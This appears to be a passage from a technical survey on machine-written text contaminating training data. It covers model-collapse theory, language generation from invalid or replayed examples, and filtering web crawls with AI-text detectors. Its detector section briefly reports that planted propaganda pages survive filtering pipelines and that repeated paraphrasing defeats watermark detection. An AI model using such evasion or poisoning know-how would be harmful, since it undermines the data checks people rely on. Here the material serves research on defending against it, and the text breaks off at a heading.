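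The task is now to learn the region where the previous classifier is wrong, from examples that certainly lie in it and unlabelled examples from everywhere. Methods for this kind of problem have existed since the early 2000s. The new classifier reverses the old one's answers inside the learned region and keeps them elsewhere. Its expected error is at most of order

√(d/((1 − ε)nt)),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the family of classifiers is. Compared with clean data, the bound is twice as large at ε = 0.75 and about three times as large at ε = 0.9, but it always goes to zero. For the rare example above, a single human label that contradicts the model can outweigh any number of copied ones.

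The algorithm requires ε as an input. Under Huber contamination, the learner could not bound ε from above, but here it can measure ε because it controls the contamination. It could release a classifier that always answers yes, then one that always answers no, and count how many labels disagree with each.

None of this is easy to apply to web text. The proof assumes that true labels contain no errors, but people make mistakes, so a disagreement with a model can also be a human error. The proof also assumes that every machine label comes from the learner's own last model, and it ignores computing time. Treating surprising text as more likely to be human could still be useful, although it would also favor nonsense.

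### A rate for learners in general

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, extended the analysis from means to models that learn a whole distribution. They suppose that the learner's distance from the truth falls at least as fast as n^(−p) with n clean examples, where p is the learner's rate. Each round adds fixed numbers of human and machine-written examples to the corpus, and the learner trains on all of it. After t rounds the error is at most of order

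t^(−min(p, 1 − ε)),

with an extra factor of log t when p = 1 − ε.

The proof combines the ordinary error of learning from a finite corpus, which is of order t^(−p), with the error already present in the corpus, which is at most ε times the average error of all earlier models. Suppose the earlier models' errors fell as t^(−a), with a below 1. Their average would then be 1/(1 − a) times the latest error, and ε times that average equals the latest error exactly when ε/(1 − a) = 1, or a = 1 − ε. Inherited error can therefore persist at the rate t^(−(1 − ε)), and the overall error falls at the slower of this rate and t^(−p).

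The sample mean has p = 1/2, so the theorem gives a rate of t^(−0.5) for ε below 1/2 and t^(−(1 − ε)) above it. These rates match those from the exact recursion for the standard error, except that the theorem's logarithmic factor at ε = 1/2 is slightly larger.

The threshold is higher for a slower learner. With p = 0.1, which is plausible for a flexible model in many dimensions, contamination does not change the rate until ε exceeds 0.9. Even at an unchanged rate, however, the learner may need much more data. Below the threshold, the proof's recursion multiplies the error by (1 − p)/(1 − p − ε), which is about 1.64 at ε = 0.35. A learner with p = 0.1 needs 1.64¹⁰, or roughly 140, times as much data to offset that factor. This is an upper bound, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

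Wang, Niu and Li checked the predicted rates in simulations with a mixture of two Gaussians, adding 50 real points per round for 2,000 rounds. The observed rates broadly matched the predictions for three types of learner and for shares of real data from 10% to 100%.

For their text experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on Wikipedia articles and the model's own output. Each round used about a million tokens.

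- With no human text (ε = 1), the variety of the output fell almost to nothing, and perplexity on held-out articles rose steadily.
- With 10% human text (ε = 0.9), variety stayed close to that of the model trained only on human text, and perplexity kept falling.

The result at ε = 0.9 is encouraging, but it does not test the predicted rate. The model had already learned from ordinary text before the first round, and each round continued from the previous model's parameters instead of retraining on the whole corpus. Wang, Niu and Li acknowledge that the theorem does not cover likelihood-based measures of error, such as the log loss that pretraining minimizes.

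### Why the error floor disappears

In Huber's model, more data never removes the error caused by contamination, because τ, the distance between Q and P, can stay at 1. Here the error goes to zero even at ε = 0.9. Q is an earlier estimate of P, so τ shrinks as the estimates improve, and so does the mixture's distance from P, which is ετ.

Suppose each model has unlimited data from a new mixture of human text and the previous model's output. If the first model is at distance 1 from P and ε = 0.35, later models are at distance 0.35, then 0.12, then 0.04. Fresh human text removes 65% of the remaining error each round. If Q were arbitrary instead of the previous model's output, the distance could be 0.35 every round.

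This argument needs published machine text to be a faithful sample of what the model learned. Developers fine-tune their models before release, and users choose which outputs to publish. Suppose these steps always shift the text by an amount b from the model's estimate. For a running mean, the error Δ then settles where

Δ = ε(Δ + b), or Δ = bε/(1 − ε).

The error floor returns, and repeated training makes it larger. At ε = 0.35 the final error is 0.54b, compared with 0.35b after a single round of contamination. At ε = 0.75 it is 3b, compared with 0.75b. *Strong Model Collapse* found an error floor for a similar reason, since the rule that generated its synthetic labels was wrong and never changed.

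A fault in the learner has the same effect. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive fresh real data in every round. A single systematic error, caused by stopping a mathematical process early, is enough to make them drift from the real distribution.

The fresh text must also come from P, since Wang, Niu and Li show that if it comes from another fixed distribution, the models converge to that distribution instead. If the bias in the fresh text shrinks as t^(−q), the error falls at the slowest of the three rates p, q and 1 − ε. Spam or output from unrelated models that enters the "human" stream therefore causes a lasting error unless its share declines.

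Real machine text falls somewhere between what the two theories assume. Some of it comes from a developer's own earlier models, but much comes from other companies' models, which have their own faults. If all the models improve, their output approaches P, and the optimistic theory describes it reasonably well. Huber's model better describes habits that persist from one generation to the next. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study the same kind of feedback for a learner that only has to produce valid text.

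### When the human share keeps shrinking

The rates above assume a constant ε, but the machine-written share of the web has been rising. Bakshi and Chakraborty let it change from round to round. Each of their models trains on a new sample of n_t examples, in which a share ε_t comes from the previous model, and discards all earlier data. The model estimates next-token probabilities by counting. For large samples, its expected squared error R_t follows

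R_t ≈ C/n_t + ε_t² R_{t−1},

where C/n_t is the error of a clean sample of that size.

If ε and the sample size stay constant, the error settles at 1/(1 − ε²) times the clean value. This factor is 1.14 at ε = 0.35, 2.3 at ε = 0.75 and 5.3 at ε = 0.9. If the sample size keeps growing and ε stays below a fixed limit less than 1, the error goes to zero.

The error can go to zero even when the human share shrinks to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove this when the human shares 1 − ε_t sum to infinity over all rounds, which ensures that old errors eventually fade, and the values 1/n_t have a finite sum, which keeps new sampling errors small. A human share of 1/t is enough if the sample size grows as t². *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Gaussian data, and shows that the estimate of the mean converges more slowly as the real share approaches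 zero.

These results still require the amount of human text to grow, so they are less optimistic than they sound. A share of 1/t in a sample of size t² is t human examples, so the hundredth round needs 100 times as many as the first. If people instead write a constant H documents per round while machine output grows steadily, the human share is H/n_t, and the two conditions contradict each other because both concern the sum of 1/n_t. The error settles at about C/(2H), so the model is never better than one trained on two rounds' worth of human text.

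Keeping the old data does not solve this problem. Bakshi and Chakraborty simulated training on the accumulated data, with a human share of 1/t in round t and samples that grew as t² or t³, and the models did not converge to the truth. When samples grow as t², the new human documents in round t are only about 3/t² of everything collected so far. These fractions add up to a finite number, so the early errors never fade completely.

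A learner who could recognize the human documents would have tH of them after t rounds, and an error of C/(tH). Knowing where a document came from therefore becomes more valuable as ε approaches 1. For a whole crawl, ε is still some way from 1. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at well below 1/2, although Graphite's estimate for new articles is already close to 1/2.

### The dispute over model collapse

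Researchers disagree about whether any of this threatens real language models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest skeptical case in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in loss, an unlimited increase in loss, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that models do not collapse when data accumulates.

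Their main objection is that the most alarming results come from replacing the old data in each round, whereas earlier web text remains available after a model is trained. Developers also use more data each time and filter it better. Even under replacement, total collapse can be slow. When a model simply counts outcomes, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome is left is proportional to the number of data points times the entropy of the original distribution (a measure of its variety). For web-scale data, that would be trillions of rounds.

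Rare material disappears much sooner than this estimate implies. In the same counting model, an outcome that appears once in a large dataset has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next round and an 84% chance of being gone after ten rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves consider the loss of rare data a real danger and say that its speed is unknown.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to prevent it, and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. In Wang (2026), *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, chains of small GPT-2 models got worse as the synthetic share rose, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in their output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Using text from several models instead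 of one helped slightly when all the data was synthetic, but made no difference when half of it was.

Some of these claims conflict with the 2026 theorems less than they seem to, partly because fresh human text differs from reused human text. According to Wang, Niu and Li, an early experiment by Shumailov and colleagues reused a small part of the original human data in every round, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. The theorems about fresh text do not apply to this experiment because reused text contains no new information.

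Another reason is that the theorems describe what happens after very many rounds, while a developer might train ten generations of models in a decade. After ten rounds at ε = 0.75, the standard error of the running mean is 0.83, only slightly below its initial value of 1, compared with 0.32 for clean data. A researcher who stopped there could reasonably report that the models had stagnated. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), by contrast, image generators remained stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

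Skeptics of total collapse have the stronger case, since the web retains its old text and people continue to write. Slower progress and thinner coverage of rare subjects are more plausible. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that these effects would most harm communities whose languages and cultures have little text online.

Suppose models write about a rare subject only half as often as it appears in their training data. If the machine-written share of the corpus, ε, stays constant, the subject's frequency settles at (1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2) times its level in human text, which is 79% at ε = 0.35 and 40% at ε = 0.75. Fresh human text keeps the subject from disappearing, but further rounds of training don't restore its original frequency.

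## Generating valid text from contaminated examples

The results so far measure damage as a distance between distributions or as a rise in loss. Many users care about a simpler criterion, validity, which can mean that text is grammatical, that it is true, or that code runs. Validity is the only requirement in language generation in the limit, a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024.

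### The game

A language here is any infinite set of strings. The learner knows a countable, possibly infinite, list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, whose members are the valid strings, and lists its strings in any order, eventually including every one. After each string, the learner outputs a string that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is valid.

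Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for every countable collection. This was surprising because identification, an older version of the problem that E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, is impossible even for simple collections. In identification, the learner must eventually name K. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each n, the set of all positive integers except n. The adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names the full set. It then skips a number and continues until the learner names the set without that number, lists the missing number after all, and starts again. The learner therefore either settles on a wrong answer or never settles. Generation is easy in the same example because at most one number is invalid. If the learner always outputs a number larger than any listed so far, it soon stops making mistakes.

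A method by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju works for any countable collection. At step n, the learner takes the first n candidates and crosses out those that lack a listed string. It intersects the rest in order for as long as the result stays infinite, then outputs a new string from that result. The learner eventually crosses out every candidate before K that lacks a string of K, so the remaining candidates before K contain all of K. From then on, the learner always includes K in the intersection, so every string it outputs is valid.

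A learner either stops making mistakes or does not, so we can ask what share of invalid strings makes success impossible. That share is a breakdown point, defined without an average or a measure of distance. Here ε is the share of listed strings that lie outside K, so a false statement by a person counts as contamination but a correct machine-written page does not.

### Finitely many invalid strings

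A single invalid string makes the method above fail, because the learner permanently rules out K. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, let the adversary insert any finite number of invalid strings without revealing how many there are or where. They proved that a learner can still succeed for every countable collection.

*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that also allows finitely many omissions. Suppose the adversary adds a finite set A to K and leaves out a finite set B. The learner then sees a perfect list of a different language, K with A added and B removed. So it can add every finite alteration of each candidate language to its collection, which remains countable, and run a method designed for clean data. Eventually, all its outputs belong to the altered K. Once every string in A has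 appeared, they are valid in K too, because the learner never outputs a string already on the list.

Contamination can still remove any guarantee about how many examples the learner needs. For some collections, a learner given clean data makes no more mistakes after a fixed number of examples, whatever the target. Raman and Raman constructed a countable collection that has this property but loses it if the adversary may corrupt one example. Every finite collection keeps the property, although the required number of examples depends on the number of invalid strings.

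### When invalid strings keep coming

Invalid text never stops appearing on the web, so Mehrotra and colleagues track the share of the first n strings that are invalid, counting each distinct string once. This share can tend to zero even if there are infinitely many invalid strings. For example, if they appear at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, only 20 of the first million strings are invalid.

Suppose that k candidates each miss at most a share ε of the first n strings. Together they miss at most kεn, so at least

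(1 − kε)n

of the strings belong to all k languages. With k = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is at least 700 of the first 1,000. If kε is below 1 and the bound keeps holding as n grows, the k languages must have infinitely many strings in common. The learner does not need to know which of them is K, because any string in the common part is valid in all of them.

To handle an infinite list of candidates, the learner gives each one its own threshold: 1/4 for the first, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on. The thresholds add up to 1/2, so at least half of the listed strings belong to all the candidates that stay within their thresholds at once. If the invalid share tends to zero, K eventually stays within its threshold, however small that is.

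But the learner only ever sees the beginning of the list, so it can't tell which candidates will stay within their thresholds for good. Some wrong candidates drift above and below theirs forever. The algorithm of Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ranks candidates instead of eliminating them. At step n it does the following:

1. For each of the first n candidates, find the step since which its missed share has stayed within its threshold. If the share is above the threshold now, use n + 1.
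2. Add the candidate's position in the original list. The sum is its penalty.
3. Sort the candidates by penalty, lowest first.
4. Intersect them in this order for as long as the common part stays infinite, and output a new string from it.

Penalties never fall. K's penalty stops rising at some value p, while the penalty of a candidate that keeps crossing its threshold grows without limit. Candidates beyond position p in the original list also have penalties above p. So only finitely many candidates stay ahead of K, and all of them eventually stay within their thresholds. By the counting argument, they have infinitely many strings in common with K. K is therefore always among the candidates intersected, so the output is valid.

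Every countable collection thus remains generable when the share of invalid strings tends to zero. This holds even if the adversary omits any number of valid strings, as long as it still lists infinitely many, because the learner does not have to output every valid string to succeed.

The algorithm can be extremely slow. If K is 20th on the list, its threshold is about one in two million. If invalid strings appear at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, their share falls below that threshold only after about 55 million strings. The learner also needs information about whether an intersection is infinite, which it can't get by testing strings one at a time.

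### The breakdown point at a constant share

If a constant share ε of the examples is invalid, whether a learner can succeed depends on the collection of languages. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that a learner can succeed for every collection of k languages if ε is below 1/k. At ε = 1/k, there is a collection of k languages for which no learner can succeed.

For k = 2, let the candidates be the even numbers and the odd numbers, and let the adversary list 1, 2, 3 and so on. Half of the list is invalid whichever language is the target. Every output is invalid in one of the two languages, so the learner makes infinitely many mistakes in at least one of them, and the adversary can choose that one as K. For larger k, let each of the k candidates omit the numbers that leave a different remainder when divided by k. A fraction 1/k of the same list is then invalid for each candidate, and no number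 belongs to all of them, so the same argument applies.

Whether generation fails for the even and odd numbers at exactly 1/2 depends on the definition. The main theorem of Mehrotra and colleagues on constant shares requires the invalid share to be at most ε at every step from some point on. After an odd number of strings, more than half are invalid for one of the two languages, so no list can meet this requirement for both. A learner can therefore succeed by checking at every odd step which language contains the majority of the strings. Generation does fail if we add 0 to both languages and list it first. The list 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on then keeps the invalid share within 1/2 for both languages at every step, and the languages have only 0 in common. If the definition only requires the invalid share to approach 1/2, generation fails for the original example without this change.

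By the theorem, a collection is generable at share ε if and only if every finite group of its languages that could all explain the same list has infinitely many strings in common. A language can explain a list if the share of strings in the list that fall outside the language eventually stays within ε.

No constant share of contamination is therefore safe for all collections. Three languages are enough to cause failure at ε = 0.35, and a hundred are enough at ε = 0.01. However, some large collections can tolerate heavy contamination. Suppose the candidates differ only on 100 disputed facts, each of which may be true or false. There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, but they all contain the same sentences about everything else, so a learner can succeed at any ε below 1 by never mentioning the disputed facts.

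### How much of the language the output covers

A learner that avoids every disputed string may output only a small part of K. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a learner which only outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a success for English. A further requirement is that the output cover a fair part of K. To measure this, we list the strings of K in a fixed order, such as shorter ones first, and find the share of the first m strings that the learner ever outputs. The density is the share it maintains as m grows.

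Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed that a learner with clean data can reach a density of at least 1/8 for every countable collection. The same bound holds when finitely many strings are invalid or missing, because finitely many changes do not affect density.

Infinitely many invalid strings can reduce the density to zero, however rare they are. Suppose K is either the set of all positive integers or the set of squares. The adversary lists the squares in order, except that at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on it lists the next number that is not a square. Every positive integer eventually appears, so the list is complete for either K. If K is all the positive integers, the list has no invalid strings. If K is the squares, the share of invalid strings tends to zero. The learner must eventually output only squares, because K might be the squares. If K is all the positive integers, that output covers a zero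 share of K, even though the data are clean. The learner fails only because it can't rule out contamination, much as clean data did not by themselves allow a short confidence interval when ε was unknown.

This failure does not always occur either. If the disputed sentences in the earlier example make up 1% of each candidate language, the learner can keep every new string from the other 99% as a possible output at every step.

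A learner can also regain positive density if easier strings come first. Mehrotra and colleagues call a list M-bounded if, from some point on, the nth string, when valid, is among the first Mn strings of K. The list of squares is not M-bounded for the integers, since its nth entry is roughly n². If the list is M-bounded and its share of invalid strings tends to zero, a learner that knows M can reach a density of almost 1/(2M) for every countable collection.

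To see why, suppose nearly all of the first n strings belong to the common part from which the learner draws. Those strings are among the first Mn strings of K, so the common part contains almost 1/M of the first Mn strings. The learner may lose half of this fraction because the adversary can list strings before the learner outputs them.

| Invalid strings in the list | Valid output for every countable collection? | Density that a learner can guarantee |
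|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | At least 1/8 |
| Finitely many | Yes | At least 1/8 |
| Infinitely many, share tending to zero | Yes | None |
| The same, with an M-bounded list | Yes | Almost 1/(2M) |
| Constant share ε | No, but yes for fewer than 1/ε languages | None |

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest this may help explain why curriculum learning, in which developers show a model easier examples first, is useful in practice. The support is indirect because their learner does not train by gradient descent. An M-bounded list also limits how much simple text the adversary can omit, which may matter more for web data than the order of the training examples.

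### When the learner's own output returns

Racca and colleagues studied replay instead of arbitrary invalid strings. At each step, the adversary may list a string from K or anything the learner has already output, including its mistakes. The statistical results on repeated training assumed a certain amount of human text in each round, but here the adversary may replay outputs without limit. When the goal is for the learner to succeed eventually, the adversary only has to list every string of K at some point.

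| Guarantee with clean data | Finite collections | Countable collections | Larger collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after a number of examples fixed for the whole collection | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Success after a number of examples that depends only on K | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
| Eventual success | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| Eventual success when each output is a whole candidate language | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

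If a fixed number of examples is enough for the whole collection, the learner can repeat the first string until it has seen that many different strings. The adversary then has nothing harmful to replay, and the learner needs no extra examples.

Racca and colleagues designed an algorithm called Witness Protection to achieve eventual success with a countable collection. The learner treats a listed string as reliable only if it has never output that string itself, so if it outputs a string too early, it can no longer use that string as evidence. The algorithm therefore reserves a string that distinguishes each pair of remaining candidates and never outputs it. If a reserved string appears on the list, it must be genuine. The algorithm only needs to test whether particular strings belong to particular languages.

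Replay can still make it impossible to guarantee success after a fixed number of examples. Suppose one candidate language is the positive integers, and for each n another contains the numbers from 1 to n, zero and all negative integers. Suppose also that a learner guarantees success on the positive integers after d different examples. The adversary lists 1 to d, then only repeats the learner's latest output. To keep its guarantee, the learner must keep producing new positive integers. But the same list is possible if K contains only 1 to d, zero and the negative integers, and then all those outputs are invalid. The learner therefore can't have such a guarantee for both languages.

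The last row of the table describes a developer who releases a whole model, from which users can publish any output. Let the four candidates be:

- zero, the negative integers and 1
- zero, the negative integers and 2
- zero, the positive integers and −1
- zero, the positive integers and −2

The adversary starts with 0, which belongs to all four candidate languages. If the learner outputs the first language, the adversary lists −1 and −2, and then every positive integer. The last two languages are both consistent with this list, because −1 and −2 could have come from the learner's own output. A safe answer must therefore be a subset of both, and none of the four candidates is. A learner that could output just zero and the positive integers would succeed, so the learner fails because it must choose an entire candidate language.

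The positive results depend on recognizing replayed strings exactly. Racca and colleagues acknowledge that people edit and paraphrase machine-written text in practice. Witness Protection would treat a paraphrased error as reliable. The algorithm of Mehrotra and colleagues can handle such errors, but its guarantee for all countable collections requires the share of errors to tend to zero. Neither theorem covers a constant share of paraphrased errors.

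### Infinite lists and finite corpora

Success in the limit guarantees little for a finite corpus. A learner could output nonsense for the first ten trillion strings and still succeed. It would fail, however, if it made one mistake in every million outputs, because it would make infinitely many mistakes.

No one can tell from a finite corpus whether the share of invalid examples tends to zero, because any corpus could be the start of a list that later becomes clean or much worse.

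The theorems also concern specially designed learners, which output only strings that all the leading candidates accept. Ordinary pretraining has no such restriction, so a model that exactly fits its corpus also reproduces the invalid text.

For a finite collection, however, the counting argument does give a definite number of examples. Let m be the largest number of strings that any group of the k languages has in common when that number is finite. The learner keeps every candidate that misses fewer than about 1/k of the examples. If the invalid share stays at or below ε, every output is valid after at most about

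(m + k)/(1 − kε)

distinct examples. The learner does not need to know ε, only that it is below 1/k. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.24, this is about 1,900 examples for two languages and 25,000 for four. With five languages kε exceeds 1, and the argument gives no guarantee at any corpus size. Applying the formula to web text would require a list of candidate languages, and nobody knows how to write one for English.

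## Filtering real web text with detectors and quality classifiers

Developers who filter web text have none of what the theorems assume, such as a list of candidate languages or a known covariance. They rely on experience rather than proofs, and their pipelines discard most of a crawl before training.

### How developers clean a crawl

The filtering steps are similar across corpora. *AICC* (2025) gives a typical sequence: remove exact copies, keep only pages in the wanted language, apply hand-written rules, drop pages that match blocklists, and remove near-copies. The rules check for signs that a page contains little ordinary prose, such as heavy repetition. The language filter in *Olmo 3* removes pages that a classifier scores as less than 65% likely to be English. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, adds a check for very common words, since natural sentences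 nearly always contain some.

Many developers then score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a model trained to distinguish a reference set of good pages from other pages. The choice of reference set determines what the classifier treats as good. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, people labelled the documents by hand. The reference set for *Olmo 3* consisted largely of chatbot output, so its classifier is unlikely to remove machine-written pages. Fewer developers use a detector for that purpose, but *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) mentions a group that discarded synthetic text this way.

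The filter used in robust statistics removes points only while they inflate the variance in some direction, and its error has a proven bound. A corpus pipeline has no such bound, and because it scores each page separately, it discards many harmless pages and can miss pages that look normal individually but all push the model in the same direction.

A pipeline lowers the contamination share ε only if it removes a larger fraction of contaminating pages than of clean ones. A pipeline that keeps 15% of each kind discards 85% of the crawl but leaves ε unchanged. If fluent machine-written pages pass twice as often as human ones, ε rises from 35% to 52%.

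Showing that a filter works requires comparing how often bad pages and similar clean pages survive it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) followed web pages with planted comments through a pipeline like the one for *Olmo 3*. The rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of the rest, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% survived overall. But ordinary pages with comments might have survived no more often. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) made this comparison for the output of tools that feed junk text to AI crawlers, and found that standard pipelines did not separate defective pages from clean pages of the same kind. One page of random nonsense had reached the FineWeb corpus, where the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

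### The arithmetic of an imperfect detector

For a detector with true positive rate s and false positive rate a, the pipeline keeps 1 − s of the machine-written pages and 1 − a of the human ones. The remaining share is

ε(1 − s)/(ε(1 − s) + (1 − ε)(1 − a)).

At ε = 0.35 and a = 0.01, machine-written pages make up about 5% of the remaining pages if the detector catches 90% of them, and 21% if it catches 50%.

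The false positive rate hardly affects this result. If the first detector flagged 10% of human pages instead of 1%, the remaining share would be 5.6% instead of 5.2%. False positives matter because they remove human text, a loss this formula does not count.

When machine-written text is rare, filtering with a detector can remove as much human text as machine-written text. On .edu pages, the Pew survey's corrected estimate of the machine-written share was 0.7%, and its detector wrongly flagged about 0.5% of human pages. If the detector caught 72.5% of machine-written pages, deleting everything it flagged would remove about one human page for every machine-written one.

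### A limit on every detector

For any detector, the total variation distance τ between human and machine text is at least s − a, so

s ≤ a + τ.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) drew a pessimistic conclusion from this bound. To catch 90% of machine text while flagging 1% of human text, a detector needs a τ of at least 0.89. Averaging the bound over all false positive rates also limits the AUROC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, to

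1/2 + τ − τ²/2.

Guessing gives 0.5, and at τ = 0.2 no detector can exceed 0.68. The paper argued that τ would shrink as models became better at imitating people, and it estimated a smaller τ for larger versions of GPT-2.

Someone who wants to avoid detection can also rephrase the text with another model. One experiment tested a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a model adds to its output. Five rounds of rephrasing cut the detector's true positive rate from 99.8% to below 20%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

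Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound applies to one text at a time. If n independent texts come from the same source, the distance between the human and machine distributions of the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, for any τ above zero. On the order of 1/τ² texts are enough, or about 100 at τ = 0.1. Longer texts help for the same reason. The best test flags a collection when it is more probable under the machine distribution than under the human one, but nobody can calculate these probabilities for real human writing.

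For a web corpus, this result favors scoring whole sites, because a site with thousands of generated pages can be easy to recognize even when each page is borderline. A single generated page on an otherwise human-written site remains hard to find.

### Whether undetectable text does harm

In a single round of training, machine-written text moves the data distribution by ετ, so text with a small τ is hard to detect but also does little damage by this measure. If τ = 0.05, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 6% of machine text. But at ε = 0.35, all the machine text together changes the share of any kind of document by at most 1.75 percentage points.

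Harm and detectability decrease together because any difference between the distributions of machine and human text can be used as a detector. If 90% of machine-written documents and 30% of human ones mention a price, flagging every document that mentions a price gives s − a = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If no possible detector could distinguish machine text from human text, both would contain every kind of document about equally often.

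Rare errors are an exception in practice. Suppose machine text otherwise matches human text, but one machine-written page in 100,000 gives a wrong dose for some drug, while one human page in a million gives the right dose. The total variation distance τ is then only about 0.00001, because the subject seldom comes up. Yet at ε = 0.35, 84% of the pages that give a dose for this drug are wrong, which matters to anyone who asks about it.

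Small differences also affect a model more than they help a detector. At ε = 0.35 and τ = 0.01, no detector can tell much from a single page. But the resulting bias of 0.0035 in a feature's frequency is as large as the sampling noise in about 20,000 documents, and a model trains on billions. The argument of Chakraborty and colleagues therefore applies to learning too, since a model can learn a difference from the amount of text needed to detect it. Over repeated rounds of training, a constant bias can grow, eventually reaching four times its one-round size at ε = 0.75.

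Lightly edited pages are the most likely source of such small differences. In one benchmark used in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of words. No detector can be expected to find such light edits reliably. Each page stays close to human writing, but if many people edit with the same few chatbots, the changes will tend to favor the same words.

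### What current detectors achieve

The best detectors are now very accurate on fully AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a text. On 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, as did the specialized detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. This implies that τ is at least about 0.97 for fully AI-generated text, so the gap between human and machine writing has not closed the way the 2023 paper expected.

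Web text is harder than these benchmarks. The set of human texts excluded non-English text, machine-translated spam, and old web pages with AI-written summaries added later. The detectors flagged 0.5% to 5% of recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, although newer AI models may have written some of these articles. In a smaller sample of texts where a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, the leading commercial detectors caught only 77% to 81%.

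A detector set to catch more mixed text also flags more text written entirely by people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero, another commercial detector, on essays written before ChatGPT. Counting its "mixed" label as AI use and accepting less confident results raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

A detector can also fail suddenly when a new model appears. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) trained a detector that classified 99.6% of tokens correctly when the machine text came from 21 models represented in its training data. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested detectors on models absent from their training data. They had 23 versions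 of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, and set their detectors to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of rewrites by most new versions, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

Detectors trained on new model versions can also miss text from old ones, which is a problem for a corpus with pages from many years. Those trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Running all 23 specialized detectors together caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

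Unfamiliar subject matter causes similar failures. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had models write replacements for missing proofs in mathematics papers. Given text extracted from PDFs, Pangram 4 caught 32% of the proofs by leading models, or 66% with its threshold reset to give 0.1% false positives. Huang and colleagues' own detector, trained on images of such passages, caught 92% at the same false positive rate, so the proofs differed clearly from human ones in ways Pangram had not learned to detect.

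The next table applies the formula for the remaining share to some of these results, starting from ε = 0.35.

| Detector and machine-written text | Caught | Human text flagged | Machine share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, fully AI-generated benchmark texts | 97% | 0.01% | 1.6% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.02% | 3.4% |
| Open Pangram, fully AI-generated English texts | 72.5% | 1% | 13% |
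| Pangram 4 with reset threshold, mathematical proofs | 65.6% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | 20.2% | 0.02% | 30% |
| Detector trained on Meta's earlier models, abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% | 1% | 34% |

The most accurate detectors cost too much to run on a whole crawl. According to Desai and colleagues, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. At those prices, checking the 9.7 billion documents left in *Olmo 3* after deduplication would cost about $260 million with GPT-6.1 Sol or $3.6 billion with Pangram, if the documents were as long as the benchmark texts.

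Cheaper detectors make more mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before ChatGPT, and it flagged two. The free Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 8%. Other free methods measure how predictable a text is to a small language model. One such method, tested in *When Less is More* (Han, Xu and Cai, 2026), was less accurate when a different model had written the text, and a developer filtering a crawl does not know which model wrote a page. The method's average AUROC was 0.99 when the scoring model had written the text itself. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, it was 0.85 for other older models, 0.82 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

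### Whose text the filters remove

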